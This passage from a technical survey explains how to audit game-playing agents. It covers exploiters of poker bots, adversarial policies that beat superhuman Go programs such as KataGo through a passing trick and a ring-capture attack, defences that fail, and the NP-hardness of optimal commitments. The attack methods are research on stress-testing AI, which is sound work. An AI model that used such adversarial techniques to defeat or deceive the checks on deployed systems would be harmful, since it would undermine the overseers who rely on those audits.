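Another program distinguished every hand but had trained with only pot-sized and all-in bets. When the exploiter could use only those bets, it lost 536 per game to this program, although a full best response limited to the same bets would have won 90. When Lisý and Bowling allowed the exploiter 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403. An auditor who tested only the bets used in training would have seen the exploiter lose, even though the program was much more exploitable than one that always folds.

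### Learning a best response

Timbers and colleagues used estimates learned by a neural network instead of assuming that both players check and call. Responding to a fixed agent is a single-player problem, so standard reinforcement learning applies. Before each move, their exploiter samples the agent's hidden information according to its exact probabilities and simulates possible continuations, using the agent's strategy for the agent's moves. The network learns from the results to suggest actions and predict payoffs.

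This method requires the agent's action probabilities and a list of possible hidden states that is short enough to store. If the auditor can see only the agent's moves, they can train an imitation of the agent and use it in the search. A poor imitation weakens the exploiter, but the lower bound remains valid as long as the auditor measures the exploiter's winnings against the real agent. Each experiment used about 128 of Google's TPU chips to play the games and four more to train the network.

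The researchers tested the exploiter on agents whose exploitability they already knew. The table shows the exploiter's winnings as a share of what an exact best response would win. Scotland Yard is a board game in which detectives chase a hidden fugitive around a map.

| Agent | Game | Share of the exact best response |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | Leduc hold'em | 98% |
| Random play | Goofspiel, 4 to 6 cards | 95–97% |
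| Random play | Scotland Yard, small maps | 96–99% |
| Random play | Limit Texas hold'em | 90% |
| Ten iterations of CFR+ | Goofspiel, 4 to 6 cards | 96–99.9% |
| Ten iterations of CFR+ | Scotland Yard, small maps | 95–99.9% |

Local best response achieved only about 65% against random play in limit hold'em, so learning helped considerably there. But all these agents were weak, and the researchers stopped CFR+ early to keep its strategies exploitable. When an agent's exploitability is close to zero, even a small error in the exploiter's winnings is large by comparison. The high percentages therefore don't show that the method could detect the small weaknesses of a nearly perfect agent, or that it would do as well in a much larger game.

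### Searching to a fixed depth

The learned exploiter has to train again for each new agent. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) avoids this with an exploiter that looks only a few moves ahead. The exploiter responds to the agent's actual strategy within those moves, then uses a value function to estimate what each player would receive if both played optimally from then on. After each step, it repeats the calculation from the new position. The value function doesn't depend on the agent, so the auditor can train it once for each game and reuse it in every audit. Choosing a move this way takes less computation than the standard depth-limited search that some strong poker programs use.

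If the value function is exact, the exploiter earns at least the value of the game against any agent. Local best response has no such guarantee, and in Leduc hold'em it could not make a profit against strategies trained for 34 or more iterations of CFR. The exploiter's guarantee does not limit how much it can miss, however. The exploiter assumes that the agent plays perfectly beyond the search depth, so it cannot plan to exploit later mistakes.

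Against random play in Leduc, the exploiter earned 74% of the exact best response's gain when it looked one action ahead, 96% with three actions, and 97% with five. In six-card Goofspiel, looking three actions ahead was enough for 100%. Against other agents, searching deeper sometimes reduced the gain. A deeper search can find an early mistake and steer towards it, missing a bigger mistake the agent would have made elsewhere in the game.

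Milec and colleagues also compared the three methods on Slumbot, with only pot-sized and all-in bets available.

| Exploiter | Slumbot's loss |
|---|---|
| Learned best response | 1,259 |
| Local best response | 1,388 ± 150 |
| Depth-limited response | 1,774 ± 137 |

These figures are much lower than the 4,020 from the 2016 tests, but Slumbot's author confirmed that the program was a different version. Delaying local best response until the third round no longer helped against this version. All three figures are lower bounds on the same program's exploitability, so an auditor should use the highest, which is more than twice the loss from always folding. Exploiters with more bet sizes might win more.

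### Beating a superhuman Go program

Go has no hidden information, so the exploiter doesn't have to infer anything about the agent's position. But the game has about 10^170 positions, far too many to search. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) trained exploiters, which they call adversaries, against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The exploiters could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights.

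The adversary learned by playing a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim. Like KataGo, it chose moves by tree search, but it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary's win rate rose, because an adversary that loses every game learns little. The researchers also gradually increased KataGo's visits, the number of search steps it made per move.

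The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. It secured one corner and scattered a few stones through KataGo's much larger territory. KataGo then passed, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. The rules KataGo trained with give no points for territory that still contains enemy stones, so the adversary won.

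Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a new adversary, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, it still won 72%. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

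Both adversaries beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but they lose to amateurs, so a ranking based on ordinary matches would not have revealed KataGo's weakness. The ring attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out. An overseer therefore can't assume that an agent is safe just because outsiders have no access to its network.

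### Attempts to defend KataGo

A person can easily understand and counter the ring attack. To see whether programs can be made to resist it, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each.

| Victim | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training computing, relative to the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
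| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more attack positions | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| New network design | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

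KataGo's developer had already adopted one of the defences, starting some training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary, but new versions of the ring attack beat them. Another adversary exploited an unrelated weakness by getting KataGo to give away two stones to set up a one-stone capture that the rule against repeating a position made illegal. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids.

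For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary against the current victim and training the victim against that adversary. The final victim beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. But a new adversary, trained without access to the intermediate victims, won 81% of games at 512 visits using another version of the ring attack. To a person, the versions differ only slightly and are about equally easy to counter. The victim apparently did not learn a defence that worked against all of them.

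The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the old design might cause the weakness. The new program played at roughly the level of top human players but still lost to the ring attack. The attack took more compute than training the victim, because the researchers had trained this victim for only 563 GPU-days, compared with over 20,000 for the original KataGo. Tseng and colleagues mention other work on a hybrid of the two designs, which was more robust to ring positions but still vulnerable.

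The 42% win rate against the second defence is below one half, so it does not by itself prove that the defence is exploitable. But the adversary is a weak player that wins by provoking blunders amateurs would avoid, and those blunders reveal a fault in the defence.

Failed attacks also made some victims look safer than they were. During the nine rounds, three victims appeared to resist the adversaries trained against them, but the final adversary, which had trained for longer, beat all three. Tseng and colleagues concluded that these victims were no more robust than the last victim, and that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

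Defending against a known attack took much less computing than finding a new one. In the second defence, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the victims. Tseng and colleagues think a Go program might become fully robust if it could train against enough different attacks, but this would require faster ways to find them.

### Adding best responses one at a time

Alternating between attack and defence resembles double oracle, which repeatedly adds best responses to a mixture of earlier strategies. PSRO does the same with approximate best responses found by reinforcement learning. Researchers have applied such methods to StarCraft and to Barrage Stratego, a shorter version of the board game Stratego. Each round includes an audit because the new best responses measure how exploitable the current mixture is.

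In Zhang and Sandholm's game of choosing the larger *k*-bit number, an overseer who fixed each weakness as it appeared would see little sign of progress. Each new best response would usually win two points, and the measured gap would stay above a fixed amount for exponentially many rounds.

The players in this game have exactly one best response in every round, so a better rule for choosing among best responses would not help. For zero-sum games given as a whole tree, the known exponential examples depend on unlucky choices among tied best responses. In one of them, chance picks one of *k* one-move games, each with payoffs of 1 and −1. One player keeps adding strategies that tie for best but gain nothing, and the gap stays at 2/*k* for at least $2^{k-1}$ rounds. With *k* = 20, the gap stays at 0.1 for at least 524,288 rounds.

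Double oracle avoids the problem in this example if it adds only responses that gain at least some minimum amount. Zhang and Sandholm leave open whether a simple change of this kind always avoids exponentially many rounds in game trees. Two variants of double oracle combine parts of strategies instead of whole ones, which guarantees that they finish in a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the tree. That bound is far too large to be useful for a game like no-limit poker.

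Another approach trains the agent and its exploiters together. Martin and Sandholm designed it in *ApproxED* (2023) for games with continuous choices, such as how much money to spend. They illustrate the difficulty with a game in which the players choose numbers *x* and *y*, one player receives *xy*, and the other loses the same amount. Both should choose zero, but if each keeps adjusting its number in the direction that currently helps, the pair circles zero forever. Whenever *x* changes sign, the other player has to relearn its response.

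Martin and Sandholm therefore train a neural network that takes the current strategies as input and outputs a response to them, so the response can change as soon as *x* does. Alternatively, they keep several candidate responses and use whichever does best. In both versions, the agent learns to reduce the exploiters' estimated gain while the exploiters learn to increase it.

The estimated gain is only a lower bound on the true gain, so training can lower the estimate either by removing the agent's weaknesses or by replacing them with ones the exploiters miss. An auditor who reused the same exploiters could not tell which had happened. In the Go experiments, the final victim would have looked safe if tested only against adversaries from earlier rounds, because only adversaries it had not trained against exposed its weaknesses.

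### Measuring the cost of an attack

Two agents can be almost equally exploitable even though one is much harder to exploit. Timbers and colleagues trained exploiters in Leduc hold'em against a program that always folds and against a strategy from seven iterations of CFR+. The exact exploitabilities were 1 and 1.01, but the CFR+ strategy was harder to learn to exploit. An auditor can show this difference by plotting the exploiter's winnings against the computation used to train it.

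Tseng and colleagues define a related measure, training-compute robustness, as the least compute needed to train an adversary that beats the agent in a given share of games without using more compute per move than the agent does. This can be divided by the compute used to train the agent to give a ratio. For a win rate of 50%, the ratio is at most 1, because an attacker could train another copy of the agent, and it is zero if the attacker already has the agent's weights. The measure is therefore most informative for win rates well above 50%.

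One objection is that such a curve measures the auditor as much as the agent. Timbers and colleagues' own experiments with Go programs support this. Their exploiter won about 20% of games against one version of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing itself, and about 40% against another. When they started training against AlphaZero with very little search and increased the search in stages, the win rate rose to around 90%. Wang and colleagues instead give the win rate as 65% against AlphaZero with full search and 90% with no search. By either account, changing the training schedule produced proof of a serious weakness, when the earlier results had not shown that AlphaZero was exploitable at all.

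The attacks on the second Go defence support the same conclusion. One new adversary won more than 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original attack had learned to beat the undefended KataGo. At 4,096 visits, its win rate levelled off at 4% after 1,401 GPU-days, but the adversary from the ninth round won 59%. An auditor who saw only the new adversary's training curve might wrongly conclude that extra search made the victim safe. The ninth-round adversary had about five times as much training and a different starting point, so the results don't show which of these explains its higher win rate.

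Running the same exploiter against two agents may not show which is more exploitable, because one agent's weaknesses may suit that exploiter better. The ranking of Slumbot and Act1 reversed when Lisý and Bowling changed only the rounds in which their exploiter could bet. Timbers and colleagues calibrated their exploiter on agents of known exploitability. This test can reveal that an exploiter is too weak to trust, but passing it doesn't guarantee that the exploiter will find unfamiliar weaknesses in a larger game.

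The curve gives an upper limit on the computing an attack needs. If an adversary wins 81% of games after using 5% as much computing as the victim's training took, an attacker with the same access needs at most that much to do the same. Later attacks can only lower this limit. Tseng and colleagues point out that an auditor usually can't find the true minimum, because that would require trying every possible way of training an adversary.

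## Why the optimal commitment is hard to compute

A commitment audit compares the agent's payoff from announcing its strategy with the highest payoff it could get by announcing any strategy. Computing the first payoff takes only one best-response search of the game tree, with the follower's ties broken in the agent's favour. The highest payoff is usually much harder to compute because the follower's response depends on which strategy the agent announces. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for matrix games and some simple trees, but a single chance move can make the problem NP-hard.

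### Matrix games

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, credit Conitzer and Sandholm (2006) with the first study of how hard optimal commitments are to compute. For two-player matrix games, Conitzer and Sandholm's method considers the follower's actions one at a time. For each column $t$, it looks for the best mix of rows that makes the follower willing to choose $t$. If $x_s$ is the probability of row $s$, the problem is

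$$\max_x \sum_s x_s\,u_1(s,t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_s x_s\,u_2(s,t)\ \ge\ \sum_s x_s\,u_2(s,t')\ \text{ for every column } t',$$

where the probabilities are non-negative and add up to one. The objective and the constraints are all linear in $x$, so this is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. Some columns have no solution because no mix of rows makes the follower choose them. The best solution over all the columns is the optimal commitment.

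In the earlier two-by-two game with rows Up and Down, the program for Left gives 2 and the program for Right gives 3.5. If the agent plays Down, which earns 3 when announced, an auditor would report a shortfall of 0.5 and could show the overseer the strategy that earns 3.5.

In matrix games, an optimal commitment is probably easier to find than an equilibrium. Bošanský and colleagues note that computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and researchers believe that PPAD-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. The order reverses in game trees, where computing an equilibrium remains PPAD-complete but computing an optimal commitment becomes NP-hard in many cases.

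Sauerberg and Oesterheld extend the method to leaders who can also promise payments that depend on the outcome. Each linear program gains a variable for the follower's expected payment. In one of their examples, the leader gets 0 in equilibrium and cannot do better with promised payments alone or a commitment to a mix of actions alone, but she gets 1/3 by combining the two.

The method depends on facing one follower with known payoffs. If the follower may be any of several types, each with its own payoffs, the auditor has to solve a linear program for every combination of responses, or 9.8 million programs for ten types with five actions each. This version of the problem is NP-hard, and Letchford shows that in many cases it is also hard to approximate. *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (2025) notes that games with two followers are NP-hard too, but shows that the leader can avoid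 the difficulty with types if she can efficiently learn to predict the type from other information. Sinha (2026) proves in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* that even an approximate solution is NP-hard to compute when players judge uncertain payoffs by a convex risk measure instead of by their average.

A game tree can be rewritten as a matrix with one column for each of the follower's pure strategies, but the matrix may be enormous. A follower with 20 information sets and three actions at each would require about 3.5 billion linear programs, one for each column, so a practical algorithm has to work on the tree itself.

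### Trees without chance or hidden information

Letchford and Conitzer (2010) found a polynomial-time algorithm for two-player game trees with no chance moves, where both players see every move. In a small example game, the follower chooses A or B and the leader then replies.

| Follower's move | Leader's reply | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Keep | 5 | 0 |
| A | Share | 1 | 4 |
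| B | Accept | 2 | 2 |
| B | Spoil | 0 | 1 |

Without commitment, the leader would reply to A with Keep and to B with Accept. The follower therefore plays B, and each player gets 2.

The algorithm works up from the leaves. At each node, it records the pairs of payoffs that the leader can bring about by committing to some strategy below that node:

- At a leaf, the only pair is the leaf's own payoffs.
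- At a leader node, the leader can bring about any pair available in one of the branches, or any mixture of pairs from different branches. Mixing more than two branches never helps, because only two players' payoffs matter.
- At a follower node, a pair survives only if it gives the follower at least the punishment value of every other branch. A branch's punishment value is the lowest payoff to which the leader can hold a follower who enters that branch and then plays as well as possible.

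In the example, the leader can achieve any mixture of (5, 0) and (1, 4) after A, with her payoff written first. After B, she can hold the follower to 1 by threatening to spoil, so the follower will play A only for a payoff of at least 1. The algorithm therefore discards every mixture that gives the follower less. The best remaining pair for the leader is (4, 1), which she achieves by keeping with probability 3/4. She can get at most 2 after B, so the optimal commitment gives her 4.

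The leader needs the threat to get 4. If it had to reply to B with Accept, the follower would play A only for a payoff of at least 2, and the leader could get only 3. An auditor who examined the leader's reply to B in isolation would see it choose an outcome worse for both players. If the overseer corrected this apparent mistake and changed nothing else, the follower would switch to B and the leader's payoff would fall from 4 to 2.

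For a tree with *n* decision nodes and *m* leaves, the algorithm takes on the order of $nm^2$ steps. If the leader can commit only to a pure strategy, the algorithm records sets of leaves instead of mixtures and takes on the order of $nm$ steps for any number of followers. In the example, the leader gains nothing from a pure commitment because Keep gives the follower too little and Share gives the leader only 1, so she does best by letting the follower play B.

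### Chance and the knapsack problem

Without chance moves, a follower comparing two branches needs to know only what the leader will do in each. After a chance move, the follower's payoff is an average over many branches, so the leader can concede something to the follower in one branch to make up for harsh treatment in another. The number of combinations of these choices can double with each additional branch. Letchford shows, by a reduction from the knapsack problem, that chance moves make computing the optimal commitment NP-hard.

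A knapsack problem has *N* items. Item *i* has a value $p_i$ and a weight $w_i$, and the task is to choose the most valuable set of items whose total weight is at most *W*. In the corresponding game, the follower moves first and either stays out or enters. If it stays out, the leader gets 0 and the follower gets $-W$. If it enters, chance picks one of the items with equal probability, and the follower either pays or refuses. If it refuses, the leader either forgives or punishes.

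| What happens at item *i* | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The follower pays | $Np_i$ | $-Nw_i$ |
| The follower refuses and the leader forgives | 0 | 0 |
| The follower refuses and the leader punishes | 0 | $-Nw_i$ |

If the leader commits to punishing at item *i*, the follower loses $Nw_i$ whether it pays or refuses. The follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, so it pays. If the leader commits to forgiving, the follower refuses and both players get 0. Committing to punish at an item therefore corresponds to putting that item in the knapsack.

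Let *S* be the set of items at which the leader commits to punishing. Chance picks each item with probability 1/*N*, which cancels the factor *N* in the payoffs. A follower who enters expects

$$-\sum_{i\in S}w_i,$$

and the leader expects the total value of the items in *S*. The follower enters only if this is at least $-W$, which means that the items in *S* must fit in the knapsack. If they are too heavy, the follower stays out and the leader gets nothing.

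The leader cannot gain by randomising. If she punishes at an item with probability below one, the follower refuses and the leader gets 0 there. Any punishment the follower expects still makes entering less attractive, so forgiving with certainty is at least as good for her. The optimal commitment, pure or behavioural, therefore has the same value as the best knapsack. A polynomial-time algorithm for finding it would also solve the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

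The result doesn't depend on the tie-breaking rule. Suppose the weights are whole numbers, paying costs the follower slightly less than being punished, and staying out costs it $W+\tfrac12$ instead of $W$. Then the follower strictly prefers to pay when the leader will punish, and it strictly prefers entering to staying out exactly when the items fit.

### An agent that passes every local check

Suppose there are three items with values 3, 4 and 5, weights 2, 3 and 4, and a weight limit of 5. The leader makes one binary decision for each item, so there are eight pure commitments.

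| Items at which the leader punishes | Total weight | Does the follower enter? | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | Yes | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | Yes | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | Yes | 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 5 | Yes | 7 |
| 1 and 3 | 6 | No | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 | No | 0 |
| All three | 9 | No | 0 |

The best commitment is to punish at items 1 and 2, which gives the agent a payoff of 7. Suppose training has produced an agent that punishes only at item 3, for a payoff of 5. An auditor who checks the agent one decision at a time will find nothing to improve. If the agent stops punishing at item 3, its payoff falls to 0. If it also punishes at item 1 or 2, the follower stays out and the payoff again falls to 0. Punishing occasionally at item 1 or 2 doesn't help either, because the follower would refuse there and the agent would gain nothing.

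Changing two decisions at once doesn't help either. If the agent replaces item 3 with item 1 or item 2, it earns only 3 or 4. To reach 7, it has to change all three decisions together. A training method that makes small adjustments and keeps those that raise the payoff would also leave this agent's strategy unchanged.

In larger games, improving a commitment can require changing more decisions at once. Suppose the weight limit is 20, one item has weight 20 and value 19, and 20 other items each have weight 1 and value 1. An agent that chooses the heavy item earns 19, while the best commitment chooses all the light ones and earns 20. The agent can raise its payoff only by changing all 21 decisions. If the heavy item is worth only 10, the agent earns half the optimum and must change at least 12 decisions at once to do better.

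A best-response audit avoids this problem because a responder with perfect recall can make its decisions separately. In the knapsack game, the leader's decisions are all subject to one shared limit, the total loss the follower will accept before it stays out.

A computer can solve these games easily. The standard method for knapsack problems builds a table with one entry for each item and each possible weight, so it takes about *N* × *W* steps, or 15 for the three-item example. The method becomes impractical when the weights are very large. A limit with 50 digits fits on one line but would require a table with about 10^50 columns. Hard instances of the commitment problem therefore have payoffs with many digits. Bošanský and colleagues' FPTAS for trees with chance is based on rounding those payoffs.

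### Auditing optimality is coNP-hard

Letchford's theorem concerns finding the best commitment, but an auditor has the slightly different task of deciding whether a given strategy is already the best. The following derivation adds one move to Letchford's game to show that this is hard too.

In a knapsack problem with whole-number values, deciding whether some set of items fits and is worth at least a whole-number target *K* is NP-complete. Suppose the leader moves first and chooses between the knapsack game and a safe leaf that gives her a payoff of $K-\tfrac12$. The agent under audit always chooses the safe leaf.

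Its strategy is an optimal commitment exactly when the best knapsack is worth less than $K-\tfrac12$. Mixing between the safe leaf and the knapsack game cannot earn the leader more than the better of the two, because it only averages their payoffs. Total values are whole numbers, so the condition holds exactly when no set of items that fits is worth $K$ or more. The auditor's answer is therefore yes exactly when the knapsack answer is no, which makes auditing optimality coNP-hard. A polynomial-time audit that was correct for every such game would imply that P equals NP.

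If the agent's strategy is not optimal, a better commitment proves it, and the auditor can compute that commitment's payoff to the leader with one search of the tree. The proof can always be short, because once the follower's response is fixed, the leader's best probabilities solve a linear program of about the size of the tree. The audit is therefore in coNP, and it is coNP-complete for trees with chance nodes.

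If the strategy is optimal, there may be no comparably short proof. If every optimal commitment had a proof checkable in polynomial time, the audit would also be in NP, and NP would equal coNP, which most researchers think is false. A failed search for a better commitment is therefore as inconclusive as a failed attempt to exploit the strategy.

Particular strategies can still have short proofs of optimality, because the complexity result rules out only a method that provides a short proof in every case. In the three-item example, if *K* is 7, the safe leaf has a payoff of 6.5. Items 1 and 2 are together worth 7, so the agent's strategy is not optimal. If *K* is 8, the safe leaf has a payoff of 7.5. No item is worth more than 1.5 per unit of weight, so no set with a weight of at most 5 can be worth more than 7.5. This calculation is a short proof that the agent's strategy is optimal.

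Like the earlier NP-hardness results, these assume that P and NP differ. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow advises readers not to expect AI to settle whether they do soon. Even if P and NP differ, NP-hardness does not imply that the audit takes exponential time. Researchers used to draw that conclusion from a stronger conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, but Fortnow's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) refers to an algorithm that refutes it. Fortnow predicts that, in practice, this algorithm will never beat the standard method for solving logical formulas.

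Even when the general problem is NP-hard, it may be worth an auditor's time to try to solve a specific game. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) points out that current software can often solve or closely approximate practical instances of NP-complete problems.

### Which features make the problem hard

The table starts from a two-player game tree with no chance moves, where both players see every move, and then adds other features. The results come from Letchford and from Bošanský and colleagues. The last column shows how hard it is to compute an optimal behavioural commitment in zero-sum games with perfect recall.

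| Feature added | Pure commitment | Behavioural commitment | Behavioural commitment, zero-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Chance moves | NP-hard | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| Hidden information | NP-hard | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| Simultaneous moves | Not covered | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| A third player | Polynomial | NP-hard | Not applicable |
| Shared positions | Polynomial | NP-hard | Polynomial |
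| Shared positions and a third player | NP-hard | NP-hard | Not applicable |

Letchford's proof for hidden information uses 3SAT and a game in which only the leader lacks information. The follower first chooses a part of the game tree, and the leader does not see which. The leader's actions then set each variable to true or false. The leader earns 1 if the follower chooses one particular part, the target, and 0 otherwise. For each clause, another part gives the follower more than the target does if the leader's assignment leaves that clause unsatisfied. Further parts lower the leader's payoff if the leader favours any variable or randomises its setting. The leader's best payoff is therefore 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 if it is not, so even an algorithm with a guaranteed error below one half would solve 3SAT.

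The result for pure commitment differs slightly from the others because Letchford lets the leader leave some information sets uncommitted. A leader who had to announce a pure action at every information set could do worse than one who announced nothing, as in Rock-Paper-Scissors.

**Simultaneous moves.** Bošanský and colleagues prove hardness for games in which the players sometimes move at the same time but otherwise see everything. Their proof uses the leader's own randomness in place of chance moves. The leader picks one of the *N* items while the follower either enters or guesses the item. A correct guess gives the follower such a high payoff that the leader must pick every item equally often, since otherwise the follower would guess the most likely one. If the leader picks evenly, guessing gives the follower an average of exactly $-W$, the same as staying out in Letchford's game. The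 follower then decides whether to enter based on whether the leader's chosen items fit in the knapsack.

A leader whose items leave some room in the knapsack might gain by picking the valuable ones more often. The proof therefore includes at least *W* items of weight 1 and value 1. A leader with room to spare can always add one of these, which is worth more than changing how often the others are picked.

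**A third player.** Letchford's proof for three players also replaces chance with the leader's own mixing, but here a second follower enforces the mix. The leader and this follower take turns, and each can end the game. For three equally likely outcomes, the game has the following steps:

1. The follower ends the game with 2/3 for itself and 0 for the leader, or continues.
2. The leader ends the game with 1/3 for herself and 1 for the follower, or continues.
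3. The follower ends the game with 1/2 for itself and 0 for the leader, or continues.
4. The leader chooses between 2/9 for herself and 1 for the follower, or 1 for herself and 0 for the follower.

At step 4 the leader wants to take 1 for herself, but the follower will continue at step 3 only if it expects at least 1/2. She therefore gives the follower 1 exactly half the time. At step 1 the follower will continue only if it expects at least 2/3. The leader provides this at the least loss to herself by ending the game at step 2 with probability 1/3. Each of her three endings then has probability 1/3, as if chance had chosen among them. Letchford replaces all but one of these endings with item branches like those in the knapsack game, where the third player decides whether to pay, and keeps the changes to the leader's payoffs small enough that the probabilities stay the same.

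This construction requires a leader who can randomise. With pure commitments, the algorithm for trees still works for any number of players, because play follows a single path and the leader only needs to deter each follower from leaving it.

**Shared positions.** In many games, different sequences of moves lead to the same position. Storing that position once, instead of copying it into every branch, can make the game's description exponentially smaller. But the leader must then behave the same way there however play reached it. Letchford uses this constraint to encode logical formulas. Each variable has one shared position, which play can reach from every clause containing that variable, and the leader's action there must suit all of those clauses.

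With two players and pure commitments, shared positions cause no difficulty. Letchford's algorithm goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst for the leader and tests whether she can achieve each one. At any position that can still lead to the desired outcome, she heads for it, and everywhere else she keeps the follower's payoff as low as possible. These aims never conflict, because a follower who deviates to a position from which play returns to the same outcome gains nothing. Bošanský and colleagues replace the separate tests with three passes over the game. The first computes the follower's punishment value at every position, the second computes the least that an outcome must give the follower for play to reach each position, and the third chooses the leader's best outcome among those that give the follower enough to be reached. This reduces the running time by a factor proportional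 to the number of outcomes.

The conflict returns when the game has a third player. In Letchford's proof, the leader's action at each shared position gives a payoff of 4 to one follower and 0 to the other. An action that deters one follower therefore attracts the other, and finding a set of actions that works at every position is equivalent to satisfying a Boolean formula.

An agent may be able to bind itself at only some decisions, or may have to give up some payoff to do so. An optimal pure commitment can still be computed in polynomial time in a tree without chance or hidden information, for any number of players. With shared positions, the problem becomes NP-hard even for two players. Letchford's summary leaves open the case of behavioural commitment in a two-player tree with such limits.

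### Why zero-sum games are easier

In a zero-sum game, the leader never wants to make a branch more attractive to the follower, so she has no budget to divide among the branches.

This allows the auditor to compute the optimal commitment with a single linear program, even in a tree with chance and hidden information. The program has a variable for each entry in the leader's sequence-form strategy and a variable $V(I)$ for each of the follower's information sets. $V(I)$ stands for the leader's weighted payoff from that point on, and for each of the follower's actions *a* the program requires

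$$V(I)\ \le\ \text{the leader's weighted payoff after } a.$$

Maximising the total value at the root raises each $V(I)$ to the smallest of these payoffs, which is the one a hostile follower would choose. The program is the best-response recursion with the leader's probabilities left as unknowns, and it is about as large as the tree.

Outside zero-sum games, the same inequalities do not describe the follower, who picks the action that maximises its own payoff. The leader's payoff can jump when the follower switches actions, and a linear program cannot represent such a jump. In the three-item game, the agent's payoff drops from 5 to 0 as soon as the follower's expected loss exceeds 5.

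A useful audit is still possible when a game is nearly zero-sum. Suppose two people play poker for money and the house takes a fee of at most *f* from each hand. The leader's payoff is the follower's loss minus the fee. An auditor can ignore the fee in the leader's payoff and use the linear program to find the strategy that maximises the follower's loss. No commitment can earn the leader more than this maximum loss, and the strategy found earns at least the maximum minus *f*, so it is within *f* of the optimum.

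## How signals and memory change the difficulty

In the problems covered so far, the leader announces a strategy and then plays it. If she can also send messages to the follower during play, some commitment problems that are otherwise NP-hard can be solved in polynomial time. Solving the version with messages also gives auditors a fast test for agents that send none.

### Recommendations backed by threats

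Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011), in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, study a leader who announces a probability distribution over pairs of actions, one for each player. She draws a pair, recommends the follower's action, and plays her own. The distribution must make the follower willing to obey. Bošanský and colleagues extend this model to game trees, where the follower receives each recommendation only when it reaches the decision concerned. They adapt this timing from *Extensive-form correlated equilibrium* (von Stengel and Forges, 2008).

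In a tree, this kind of commitment consists of the probability of each recommendation, the leader's action probabilities while the follower obeys, and a punishment strategy. Once the follower disobeys, the leader switches to the punishment strategy, which keeps the follower's payoff as low as she can make it. Choosing the harshest punishment doesn't reduce her own payoff, because a follower who best responds never triggers it. Bošanský and colleagues prove that some optimal commitment always has this form, so a computer can store it in about the same space as the tree.

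The following game has the same structure and results as one of their examples. The follower can stay out, which gives the leader 0 and the follower 2. If the follower enters, it chooses Left or Right, and the leader then replies.

| Follower's choice | Leader's reply | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Take | 4 | 0 |
| Left | Give | 0 | 2 |
| Right | Refuse | 0 | 1 |
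| Right | Grant | 1 | 3 |

Without signals, the leader can get at most 1. The follower enters only if it expects at least 2, and after Left it can expect that much only if the leader always gives, which earns her nothing. She does best by announcing Take after Left and Grant after Right. The follower then enters and goes Right.

With signals, the leader tosses a coin once the follower has entered:

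- On heads, she recommends Left. If the follower obeys, she takes or gives with equal probability, which averages 2 for her and 1 for the follower. If it goes Right instead, she refuses, and it still gets 1.
- On tails, she recommends Right. If the follower obeys, she grants, so she gets 1 and the follower gets 3. If it goes Left instead, she takes, and it gets 0.

The follower never gains by disobeying. Entering gives it 2 on average, the same as staying out, so it enters and the leader gets 1.5. The leader gains at the expense of the follower, whose payoff falls from 3 to 2.

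The leader must toss the coin after the follower enters, because a follower that already knew the coin had landed heads would stay out. In general, a leader with one follower gains nothing by sending all her recommendations at the start. Each message would leave the follower facing an ordinary commitment, and the leader could do at least as well by making the best of these commitments without signaling. For the same reason, signals add nothing in two-player matrix games, where the follower moves only once.

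### Why signals make the calculation easier

For game trees without chance nodes, Letchford and Conitzer's algorithm records the pairs of payoffs that the leader can bring about at each node. At the follower's nodes, a leader without signals can steer the follower into one branch or the other, so the pairs available in the two branches remain separate sets. If she can send signals, she can also choose randomly which branch to recommend, which adds every mixture of pairs from the two branches. Plotted with one player's payoff on each axis, the pairs then fill a convex polygon.

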